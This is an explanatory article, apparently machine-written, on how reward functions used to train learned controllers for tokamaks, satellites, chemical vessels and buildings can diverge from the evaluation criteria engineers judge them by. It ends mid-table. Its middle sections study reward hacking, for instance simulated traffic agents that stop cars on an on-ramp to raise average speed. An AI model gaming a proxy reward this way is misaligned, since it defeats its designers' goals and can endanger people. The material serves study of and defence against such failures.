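# Mismatch between training reward and evaluation criteria in learned controllers for safety-critical systems

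## What a learned controller is trained on and what it is judged by

A controller is the part of a machine that reads the instruments and sets the actuators, such as valves, motors, magnets or heaters. For most of the last century, engineers wrote controllers by hand. The most common kind, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, calculates its command from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. An engineer tunes three numbers in this formula until the machine responds as intended. A learned controller replaces the formula with a neural network. A reinforcement learning algorithm sets the network's thousands of internal numbers by trial and error, usually in a simulator.

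At each step of trial-and-error training, the algorithm receives a number, the reward, and adjusts the network to collect more of it. A plant operator or regulator judges the controller by evaluation criteria, such as whether the temperature stayed under its limit, how long the plant took to settle and how often it failed. People set these criteria independently of the reward, so a controller can do well on the reward and badly on the criteria. That gap is a safety problem where a mistake can hurt somebody. Its size depends heavily on seemingly minor features of the reward, such as its shape, its scale and the weights on its parts.

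### One valve

Take a vessel in which a chemical reaction gives off heat, and a valve that lets cooling water into a jacket around it. The contents should stay at 80 °C. Above 90 °C the reaction can run away, so 90 °C is a hard limit. Every five seconds a controller reads the sensors and sets the valve.

Control engineers and machine-learning researchers have different words for this arrangement. *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* (2020) equates the "agent" with the controller and the "environment" with everything outside it, including the valve, the industrial process, the target signal and the sensors. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) uses the other terms in much the same form. It covers steering the hot plasma inside a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber used in fusion research.

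The *state* is the full condition of the plant at one moment, including temperatures, flows, the valve's position, the reaction rate and the scale on the pipes. The controller receives only an *observation*, the part of the state that the sensors measure. Its *action* is the command it sends, here a valve opening between 0 and 100%. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, so "policy" and "controller" mean the same thing. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a stopping point. It might last two simulated hours, or end early if the vessel passes 90 °C. The *reward* is a number given after each step, and higher is better. For the vessel, it might be 1 at exactly 80 °C, falling linearly to 0 at 70 °C and 90 °C.

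Training doesn't maximise the reward at any one step. It maximises a sum over the episode, the *return*:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, which makes later rewards count for less. Noise, starting conditions and variations in the plant change $G$ from one episode to the next, so the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest *expected return*, the average of $G$ over these random differences.

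*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for the chilled-water valves that cool hotel rooms. It acts every five minutes on 21 inputs, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.98$, so a reward just under three hours ahead counts half as much as an immediate one. The reward function penalizes discomfort, energy use above a target, moving the valve, and holding it open. The discomfort penalty is zero within 0.5 °C of the setpoint and reaches its maximum at 2 °C. The designers gave no bonus for using less energy than the target because, they explain, a closed valve would then earn reward even while guests were too hot.

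### The reward disappears when the controller runs

Tracey and colleagues point out that their controller does not compute the reward during deployment. When it runs on the tokamak, it takes in 92 measurements and sends out 19 voltage commands ten thousand times a second. A PID controller works on a measured error as it runs, whereas the learned controller is a fixed function that reflects the reward only through the network's weights.

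Because the reward is needed only during training, it can use quantities that a simulator can supply but no sensor measures, such as the exact edge of the simulated plasma. Changing the reward doesn't affect a controller already in service unless it is retrained. Some controllers are retrained regularly, such as the second version of the hotel controller, which learns each night from the day's records. It needs rewards for that training, but not to choose valve positions during the day.

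Safety limits can change after a controller has been trained, as happened with the satellite controller LeLaR. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a network in simulation to turn a 4.2 kg satellite, InnoCube, to a chosen orientation, with no limit on how fast the satellite could spin. After they had uploaded the network but before its first test, the mission tightened its safety limits so that spinning faster than 20° per second about any axis would shut the controller down. The old network worked in its first test, on 30 October 2025, but it could still have broken the limit on a large turn. The team then trained again in simulation with an added penalty for spinning faster than 10° per second.

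### What the criteria measure

Criteria for a controller come in a handful of standard forms. The thresholds below are invented for the vessel.

| Criterion | Example for the vessel | What an engineer needs to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum deviation | Never above 90 °C | One whole run |
| Time within tolerance | Within 1 °C of target for 95% of the run | One whole run |
| Settling time | Back within 1 °C, and staying there, ten minutes after a disturbance | One whole run |
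| Probability of failure | Fewer than 1 run in 10,000 passes 90 °C | Very many runs |
| Worst case | All of the above with the warmest cooling water and the slowest valve | Many runs under each condition |

Every criterion in the table depends on more than one time step, whereas a reward can be computed from a single step. This difference remains even when a designer copies the criterion's threshold into the reward, as Djebko and colleagues did. Their reward jumps once the satellite is within about 1° of its target orientation. Their flight criterion also uses 1°, but it requires the error on every axis to stay below that threshold for at least 15 seconds without a break, and the settling time runs until that stretch begins. A satellite that drifted in and out of the 1° zone every ten seconds would collect the top reward for a good part of the run but never meet the criterion. Discounting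 adds to the difference. With their $\gamma$ of 0.95 and one step per second, a reward a minute ahead counts for about 5% of an immediate one, while the seven manoeuvres in their main flight test took between 44 and 96 seconds to settle.

Average reward can also hide failures. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for the shape of the plasma in DIII-D, an American tokamak. They then retrained it without a side task in which the network predicts its own shape error. Removing the side task barely changed the mean reward, which went from 0.415 to 0.414, but the mean shape error rose from 4.0 to 4.8 cm and the spread in episode length rose from 0.7 to 21 steps. The researchers interpret the wider spread as a sign of frequent early endings that the mean reward did not reflect.

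A count of bad events is the natural evidence for criteria on a population of runs. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026), a simulation study of grid control, reports the mean return over 500 episodes and counts bad events separately. In 50,000 evaluation steps, its main controllers produced no power-flow failures and no operating points with negative damping, where oscillations grow instead of dying away. This is encouraging, but it only limits how high the event rate could be. If the steps were independent, zero events in 50,000 would rule out a rate above roughly 6 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Steps within an episode aren't independent, so the true bound is looser.

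### Why engineers don't train on the criteria

Why not drop the stand-in and pay the controller 1 for a run that meets every criterion and 0 for any other?

At the start of training, the network moves the valve more or less at random. Almost every run fails and scores 0, whether the controller went two degrees over the limit or boiled the vessel dry, so the scores give the algorithm no direction in which to improve the controller.

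A similar problem returns once the controller is good. If it fails once in 10,000 runs and the designer wants a lower rate, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, and each change to the network requires a new estimate. Sorokin and colleagues trained for a million steps in episodes of at most a thousand steps, or about a thousand full-length episodes in total. The problem is smaller when the simulator needs little computation, as with satellite dynamics. The LeLaR team's final round of training ran for a billion steps in episodes of 100, or about ten million episodes, which is enough to count rare failures. The algorithm would still have to determine which of the hundred commands in an episode caused each failure.

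Some evaluation criteria are also hard to express as a return, the sum of rewards over an episode, though people sometimes overstate this difficulty. For example, a probability of failure can be a return. If the reward is −1 when the vessel first passes 90 °C, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step, then with $\gamma = 1$ the expected return is exactly minus the probability of failure. Maximum deviation and settling time are harder, because a step's contribution depends on earlier or later steps. A designer can add a memory to the state, such as a timer or a record of the highest temperature so far, but the useful part of the reward still arrives late. Worst-case performance is the hardest to capture, because training maximises an average over the conditions in the simulator. Djebko and colleagues varied the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15% per axis, which makes a controller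 more robust, but a good average over that range does not guarantee good performance under the worst conditions within it.

Engineers write a reward that gives useful feedback at every step and hope that a controller that earns a high reward will also pass the tests. Tracey and colleagues list among the main obstacles to practical use the need for a single-number reward that an algorithm can learn from and that also leads to accurate control. They also report that changing the reward design alters how the trained controller behaves, and that careful reward shaping is essential for accuracy. Some designers keep hard limits out of the reward and use constrained training, which maximises return while keeping a separately measured cost below a ceiling.

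### Where learned controllers have run

A system is safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people, seriously damage the environment, or wreck equipment that is hard to replace. Fission reactors clearly qualify, but hotel cooling doesn't, because a bad valve command usually just makes a room too warm. Tokamaks and satellites qualify mostly because of the possible damage to equipment. Losing control of the plasma's vertical position can damage a tokamak, and a fast spin could strain the InnoCube satellite's antenna rods, weaken its radio link and disrupt its solar tracking, with no crew able to reach it for repairs.

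Fusion has some of the best hardware evidence. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) put the first learned magnetic controller on DIII-D. They trained it on discounted reward but judged it by shape error in centimetres. Over the last 100 milliseconds of control in 11 plasma discharges, the better of their later controllers mostly kept the average error under 1.2 cm. The newer controller from Sorokin and colleagues has also commanded DIII-D's magnets, in two discharges. In an independent simulator, it held one target shape to 4.50 cm, compared with 1.87 cm for the machine's existing controller. Its advantage is that it copes with missing sensors.

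*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes PACMAN, a software framework for running learned controllers, and an experiment in which a learned controller alone set the actuator commands, within hard-coded machine limits. In *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, gHale (2026) reports five PACMAN experiments on a real fusion device. On a different machine, *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) reports more than ten discharges in which a learned controller took over.

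At least one industrial plant uses learned controllers. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports that they directly run acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, with the plant's existing safety functions still in place. The companies' early efficiency figures are a 10–15% cut in steam and in amine, the chemical that absorbs the gas, and about 5% less power. The announcement also mentions better stability but gives no failure rate, and the detailed evaluation was still under way.

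In orbit, LeLaR met its 1° criterion in all seven manoeuvres. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) compares this with three out of seven for the satellite's ordinary controller, but rightly treats the comparison only as context, because nobody had tuned that controller for high accuracy. Seven manoeuvres is also a small sample. Even if they were independent, seven successes would rule out only true success rates below about 65% at 95% confidence. The fusion results are similarly limited, with at most tens of discharges and control lasting seconds.

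Much of the other recent work is done only in simulators. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) trains and tests on a simulated plant, in episodes of 400 half-second steps where a failed step earns a reward of −1. Ali and colleagues say that learned building controllers rarely run outside simulators. Their own controller runs in "shadow" on 104 hotel units, logging its advice but never carrying it out, and they claim no comfort or energy gains from it.

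Learned control is less advanced for fission reactors. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Possibilities of reinforcement learning for nuclear power plants*, found little research on the subject. By late 2025, *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) cited several studies of microreactors and of load-following, where a reactor adjusts its output to demand. Some of these studies reported better tracking than a PID controller with fixed settings. *A multi-domain physical AI agent for operating energy systems* (2026) used a simulated small reactor of 250 thermal megawatts. The nearest test on real hardware was at Purdue University, where engineers changed a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States, as Patel (2026) reported in September in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated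 Power Control*. However, automatic control doesn't have to be learned, so the Purdue test on its own is no evidence that a learned controller can run a reactor.

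## Why a reward and an evaluation criterion can rank controllers differently

Suppose an engineer has trained two controllers for the cooling vessel. Controller A holds the contents at 82 °C, which is 2 °C too warm. Controller B holds them at exactly 80 °C on 95% of the time steps, but on the other 5% they are at 92 °C, above the hard limit of 90 °C. In units of 2 °C, A's error is always 1, B's is either 0 or 6, and the limit is an error of 5.

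In these units, the reward suggested earlier for the vessel is $\max(0,\ 1 - e/5)$, where $e$ is the error. A common alternative is the negative squared error, $-e^2$. The table shows how the two controllers perform on both rewards and on two possible acceptance tests.

| Reward or test | A: always off by 1 | B: exact on 95% of steps, off by 6 on 5% | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of $\max(0,\ 1 - e/5)$ | 0.80 | 0.95 | B |
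| Average of $-e^2$ | −1.0 | −1.8 | A |
| Never off by more than 5 | Pass | Fail | A |
| Within 0.5 on at least 90% of steps | Fail | Pass | B |

If the main concern is a runaway reaction, A is the better controller, but the linear reward would steer training towards B. If the product spoils unless the vessel is close to 80 °C most of the time, B is better, but squared error would steer training towards A. Both cases are ranking mismatches, in which one controller earns more return than the other but does worse on the evaluation criterion.

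### Where the disagreement comes from

The linear reward is 0 for any error of 5 or more, so B would average 0.95 whether its excursions reached 92 °C or 200 °C. Letting the reward go negative lowers B's average only to 0.94, and B stays ahead of A until its excursions pass 120 °C.

Averaging causes the rest of the problem. In a sum over all steps, many small gains can outweigh a rare large error, whereas meeting a hard limit depends on the single worst step. Squaring penalizes large errors more heavily, which puts A ahead here, but only because B breaks the limit so often. If B went over on 2% of steps instead of 5%, its average would be −0.72, and it would beat A while still breaking the limit. Any fixed penalty has this problem, because a controller that breaks the limit rarely enough can offset the penalty with gains on other steps.

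When a reward has several terms, a controller can also make up for poor performance on one objective with good performance on another. Suppose the designer wants to reduce valve wear and subtracts $w$ times the valve's travel, in percentage points per step, from the squared-error reward. If A moves the valve by 10 points per step and B by 2, A scores $-1 - 10w$ and B scores $-1.8 - 2w$. Any $w$ above 0.1 puts B ahead. The choice of $w$ then also determines whether training favours a controller that overheats the vessel.

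Leaving a term out of the reward is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If the reward covers only temperature, valve travel carries no penalty, and training may produce a controller that slams the valve open and shut for a tiny gain in accuracy.

Adding a term to the reward can also do harm if it rewards a means as though it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. A machine waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a valuable goal, and returns to the common state. Suppose the goal has a reward of 200 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, so repeating the cycle earns about 1.95 per step. To encourage progress, a designer raises the reward in the intermediate state from −1 to 10. Staying there now earns 10 per step, compared with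 about 2.1 for completing the cycle, so the best controller under the new reward never goes on to the goal. Under the original reward, that controller earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Discounting can give late errors almost no weight. If B's bad steps all fall in the last six minutes of a two-hour run, with a step every five seconds and $\gamma = 0.98$, they receive less than one trillionth of the total weight in a return computed from the start. B's discounted squared error is then almost zero, and B ranks above A. Because training also uses returns computed from later states, it may still correct an excursion whose cause lies a minute or two earlier. But if the cause lies an hour earlier, the penalty is discounted to less than one millionth of its size in the return computed from that point.

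An average also depends on how often each condition occurs in training. Suppose B overheats only when the cooling water is warm, which happens on 1% of steps in the simulator but 5% at the plant. B then scores −0.36 in the simulator, well above A's score, and −1.8 at the plant.

A simulator learned from data can introduce another mismatch, because engineers usually train it to predict the next state and only afterwards use it to choose actions. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) took a learned model of a cart balancing a pole and searched for changes to the network's last layer that would worsen control without worsening predictions. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's fit to its validation data improved slightly. Because they searched for this failure, the result shows that it can happen, but not how often. However,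 when they compared 1,000 ordinary models of the same task on data covering the full range of states, they also found no clear relationship between fit and reward.

Finally, two rewards can have the same best controller and still produce different trained controllers. A controller with zero error at every step is the best possible under both the linear reward and squared error, and it passes both tests. The two rewards differ only in how they rank flawed controllers, which are what engineers get because of noise, delays, slow valves and limited training time.

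A designer therefore needs to know how a reward ranks the whole range of behaviour that training might produce. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) evaluates learned rewards by comparing how each one and a reference reward rank a set of runs, partly because training a controller on every candidate reward would take too much computation.

### Can a simpler reward always agree with the criterion?

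Much of the research on ranking mismatch uses the term *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward through behaviour that defeats its purpose. A well-known example is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. This literature calls the reward used in training the *proxy reward* and the objective people care about the *true reward*.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

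$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. So a single ranking mismatch, anywhere in the set of policies under consideration, is enough. If there is none, the rewards are *unhackable*. That is trivially true when one reward is constant, or when both put all policies in the same order.

A proxy that simplifies the true reward can be hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Ignoring differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1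 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

A step-shaped proxy can reverse the ranking given by a bell-shaped true reward, even though the step looks like a rough version of the bell curve. For instance, let the true reward for an error of size $e$ be $\exp(-e^2/2)$, and let the proxy be 1 for errors up to 2 and 0 beyond. A controller that is always off by 1.5 earns 0.32 in true reward and 1 on the proxy. A controller that is exact half the time and off by 3 the other half averages 0.51 in true reward and 0.5 on the proxy.

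Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, only the trivial cases are unhackable. The argument is simplest for policies that can choose a behaviour at random at the start of a run and keep to it. If two non-constant rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. If we scale both returns so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, a policy that uses the best behaviour with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise scores $\lambda$ on both.

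If another policy scores 0.6 on the proxy and 0.5 on the true reward, the coin-tossing policy with $\lambda = 0.55$ ranks below it on the proxy and above it on the true reward. The two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if every policy has the same score on both scales.

The theorem covers ordinary policies that choose each action from the present state alone, with some randomness, as well as controllers that toss a coin between the best and worst behaviour, which nobody would install. It still holds when restricted to policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

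If the list of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, some non-constant reward ranks them differently from the true reward without reversing the order of any two. This applies to an engineer choosing among twenty saved controllers. But the theorem guarantees only that such a reward exists, and the reward the engineer already has may not be one.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is very strict. Two rewards are hackable if they rank just one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either policy. They point out that a hackable reward is far from certain to cause hacking. Their theorems also assume a finite number of states and actions and a true objective that is itself a return, which not every evaluation criterion is. In practice, a designer can't expect to find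 a convenient reward that is safe to optimise without limit, and has to control which policies training can reach or how hard it optimises.

### Why performance can rise and then fall

A reversed pair of policies matters only if training moves from the better one to the worse one. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies how this happens. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If it holds in training, optimising a proxy will improve true performance at first and damage it later.

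One explanation is geometric. A policy's *occupancy measure* records how often it visits each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. The occupancy measures of all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. The further a policy lies in the reward's direction, the higher its return. Training on a proxy roughly moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face of the solid, and then along that face.

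A two-dimensional map can illustrate the problem. Let each point represent a controller whose true return is its distance north of the origin and whose proxy return is its distance north plus its distance east. Training on the proxy starts at the origin and moves north-east, raising both returns, until it meets a wall at a point 1 unit east and 1 unit north. Suppose the wall runs from there to a corner 3 units east and 0 units north. Moving along it to the corner raises the proxy return from 2 to 3 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0. Training maximizes the proxy throughout, but the true return rises only while the most direct way to increase the proxy also leads north, and it falls once the wall leaves only a route that leads south.

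The risk grows with the angle between the two rewards. It also grows as training continues, because each new wall turns the path further from the proxy's direction.

To estimate how common the effect is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial problems, such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random rewards and blended them to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. True performance rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This result shows that the effect can occur in environments that weren't designed to produce it, but the percentage may not apply to real plants, where people write rewards for a purpose.

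They also derived a rule for when to stop. The designer must supply an angle $\theta$ that is at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert R_1 \rVert.$$

Here $J_1$ is the proxy return, $\eta_i$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi_i$, and $R_1$ is the part of the proxy's direction that lies within the space of possible policies. The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of change in behaviour. When it gets too small, some true reward consistent with $\theta$ could be falling.

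On the map, the angle is 45° and the right side of the stopping rule is 1. The proxy rises by 1.41 per unit of distance on open ground, so training continues there. Along the wall it rises by only 0.45, which is less than 1, so the rule stops training at the wall, where the true return is highest.

The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. On the map, the loss arises because distance east is also at 45° to the proxy, so the rule has to allow for the possibility that distance east is the true return. If it were, walking on would have raised the true return from 1 to 3.

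For a plant controller, occupancy measures are also hard to estimate when there are many states, and the guarantee no longer holds if the designer's $\theta$ is too small. If engineers can compute the evaluation criterion in a simulator, it is probably easier to score saved controllers on it during training and see directly when they start to do worse.

### What happened when researchers built faulty rewards

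Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran an early systematic experiment in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars on a highway, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the networks on a separate true reward.

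| Task | Fault in the proxy | Did true return fall with larger networks? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | – |
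| Pandemic | No term for political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | An added penalty for shooting | No | – |

The clearest case is a highway with an on-ramp, where the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commute time. Smaller networks learned to merge their cars into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the people on the ramp never reached their destinations.

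The abruptness is the most worrying part for anyone approving a controller, because an engineer who tested the smaller networks would have seen proxy and true return agree reasonably well, with nothing in the trend to warn of the change. Factors other than network size also triggered the mismatch. In traffic, finer control over acceleration left the proxy return about the same but lowered the true return. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm with the movement proxy, but longer training did, after an early period in which both returns rose.

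Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward can miss a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues computed this correlation over 30 runs for each network they examined. It was clearly positive in most cases, even where hacking occurred, and negative only for the speed-for-commute proxy. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would give 50%.

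The researchers chose the faults, so five failures out of nine doesn't show how often such failures occur in general. Whether a result counts as a failure also depends on the choice of true reward. In the glucose task, the true reward was the expected cost to a patient who is short of money, at \$1,350 for an emergency visit and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin. The larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more. Most doctors would presumably call that result a success. Later researchers reversed the two measures in the same task, using health as the true reward and cost as the proxy.

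### Staying close to a controller that already works

Designers usually pick a proxy because it matches the true objective in familiar situations. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore assumes that a *base policy* exists, such as an imitation of human drivers, and calls a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of $r > 0$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy.

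Unlike the strict definition from Skalse and colleagues, this one excludes harmless disagreements and gives a clear threshold. The threshold is also natural for an engineer replacing an existing PID controller, since the new controller should be no worse than the old one.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let $\Delta$ be the improvement in proxy return over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy reward under that policy. Let $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measure how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. It is the average of $\mu_{\text{new}}/\mu_{\text{base}} - 1$ over the states and actions that the new policy visits, where $\mu$ is the frequency of a visit. Then

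$$\text{improvement in true return} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

in standard deviations of the true reward. With $r = 0.8$, $\Delta = 0.9$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the true return must improve by at least 0.375. If the same proxy gain requires $\chi^2 = 4$, the bound is −0.375, and the new policy may be worse than the old one.

The guarantee holds only if the new policy stays within situations that the base policy sometimes reaches. This seriously limits its value for safety, because a good existing controller rarely encounters emergencies, and a correlation measured in normal operation is little evidence about them.

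Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training method by subtracting a penalty for distance from the base policy. They estimate the distance with a second network, which learns to distinguish the two policies' states and actions. The table gives median true returns over five training runs, where higher (less negative) numbers are better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
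|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a penalty on different actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with a penalty on different states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone was disastrous in all three tasks. Penalising differences in actions, which is close to common practice for language models, prevented the disaster but did not improve results in the pandemic and glucose tasks. In the glucose task, this is because a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step is close to it in actions, even though the shortfall builds up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states visited captures this deviation directly. Any slow process with small repeated commands,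 such as heating or cooling a large vessel, could go wrong in the same way.

These results are averages, so they don't show whether any simulated patient had a dangerous episode. Each figure also comes from the penalty strength that gave the best true return. A designer can find that strength only by measuring the true return, which is feasible when the evaluation criteria can be computed in a simulator but not when the true objective is unknown.

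Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found another weakness. Policies trained with this method still visited some situations that the base policy never reached, because the second network had too little training to estimate the distance properly. Training it more thoroughly reduced these visits. They also replaced the objective. Their method considers every possible true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy and maximises the return under the worst of them, which gives a tighter guarantee:

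$$\text{improvement in true return} \ \ge\ r\Delta - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta^2}.$$

For the example with $r = 0.8$, $\Delta = 0.9$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.375 to about 0.46. In experiments on the same three tasks and two others, the new method did better in the worst case and stayed competitive on the true reward. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose $r$. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for glucose.

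Staying close to a base policy is less attractive when the base policy is poor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) instead corrects the proxy reward. The method trains a policy on the proxy, compares its runs with runs from a reference policy, and has a judge pick the better run in each pair. It then learns a correction that mainly lowers the reward where the proxy overrated bad behaviour, and repeats the process. With the reference policies tested, this did better than penalising distance from the reference. The judge was a program with access to the true reward, so the result leaves out most of the errors that human judges and learned reward models make.

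Even with that advantage, performance in the glucose task eventually got worse again when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. The traffic and pandemic policies held steady or improved with the longer training.

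## Writing the evaluation criteria before the reward

In the experiments on faulty rewards, researchers could measure the damage because they had written the true reward themselves. An engineer working on a cooling vessel has no true reward to consult, so they have to write evaluation criteria that define acceptable behaviour, and should do so before anyone designs the reward. Without separate criteria, the reward is the only definition of good behaviour and cannot be checked against anything else. If the criteria are written after training, the team may set them to fit the controller it already has. For example, after months of work on a controller that drifts 3 °C from its target, a team can easily come to accept a tolerance of 4 °C.

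### From a hazard to a number

The procedure begins with a hazard analysis. In one common method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design with prompts such as "more", "less", "late" and "reverse", and asks what could cause each deviation and what harm could follow. For the vessel, "more temperature" leads to a runaway reaction, and "late cooling" can cause one.

The team uses the hazards to write safety requirements for the whole system, without assuming any particular kind of controller. Suppose the requirements allow the vessel to run away at most once in a million runs. With an emergency shutdown that triggers at 90 °C, the controller does not have to meet that limit alone. If the shutdown fails 1 time in 100, independently of the controller, the controller may let the temperature pass 90 °C in at most 1 run in 10,000. If the controller and shutdown share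 a temperature sensor, they can fail together, and the 1-in-10,000 limit is too high.

"Never above 90 °C" is still too vague to test. A complete criterion has six parts, given here with invented values for the vessel:

- Quantity: the reading of the hottest temperature sensor, taken every second.
- Limit: 90 °C.
- Time window: from the first feed of chemicals until the vessel is empty.
- Operating conditions: cooling water between 5 and 25 °C, and a valve that takes up to 20 seconds to open.
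- Required probability: at least 9,999 runs in 10,000 stay within the limit.
- Confidence: 95%.

The controller must meet the required probability, and the confidence level sets how strong the test evidence for this must be. At 95% confidence, a controller that falls short of the required probability would pass the tests at most 5% of the time. These two figures largely determine how many test runs the team needs.

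The last step is to write a verification plan, which sets out how to test each criterion. People other than the reward's designers should be responsible for the plan, because designers who know the exact tests can tune the reward to those tests, even unintentionally.

### Three requirements for a delivery vehicle

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) applies this procedure to a small example. Its method, AMLAS-RL, adapts a method for building safety cases for supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. AMLAS-RL has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data and test plans, training, verification and deployment. When a check fails, the team returns to an earlier stage.

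The example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that carries goods to a destination and has enough energy for 250 time steps. The simulator places the vehicle, the destination, one obstacle and eight unsafe zones at random. The zones represent anything that might harm the goods, such as radiation. A HAZOP study found that spending a total of about 20 steps or more inside them puts the goods at substantial risk. Collisions endanger people because somebody has to retrieve the damaged vehicle.

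These findings led to three requirements. The vehicle must have a probability of at least 0.6 of reaching the destination area with energy left. It "will not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps", and it "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". The learned controller has full control of the vehicle's movement, so the team passed the requirements to the developers unchanged. If the controller had handled only the steering, the team would have had to work out its share of the requirements, as with the vessel's shutdown.

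The table sets the requirements against the six parts of a complete criterion.

| Part | Destination | Unsafe zones | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Arrival with energy left | Steps inside any zone | Contact with the obstacle |
| Limit | Must happen | 20 steps | Must not happen |
| Time window | Until energy runs out, 250 steps | Whole mission, going by the hazard study | One mission, on the likeliest reading |
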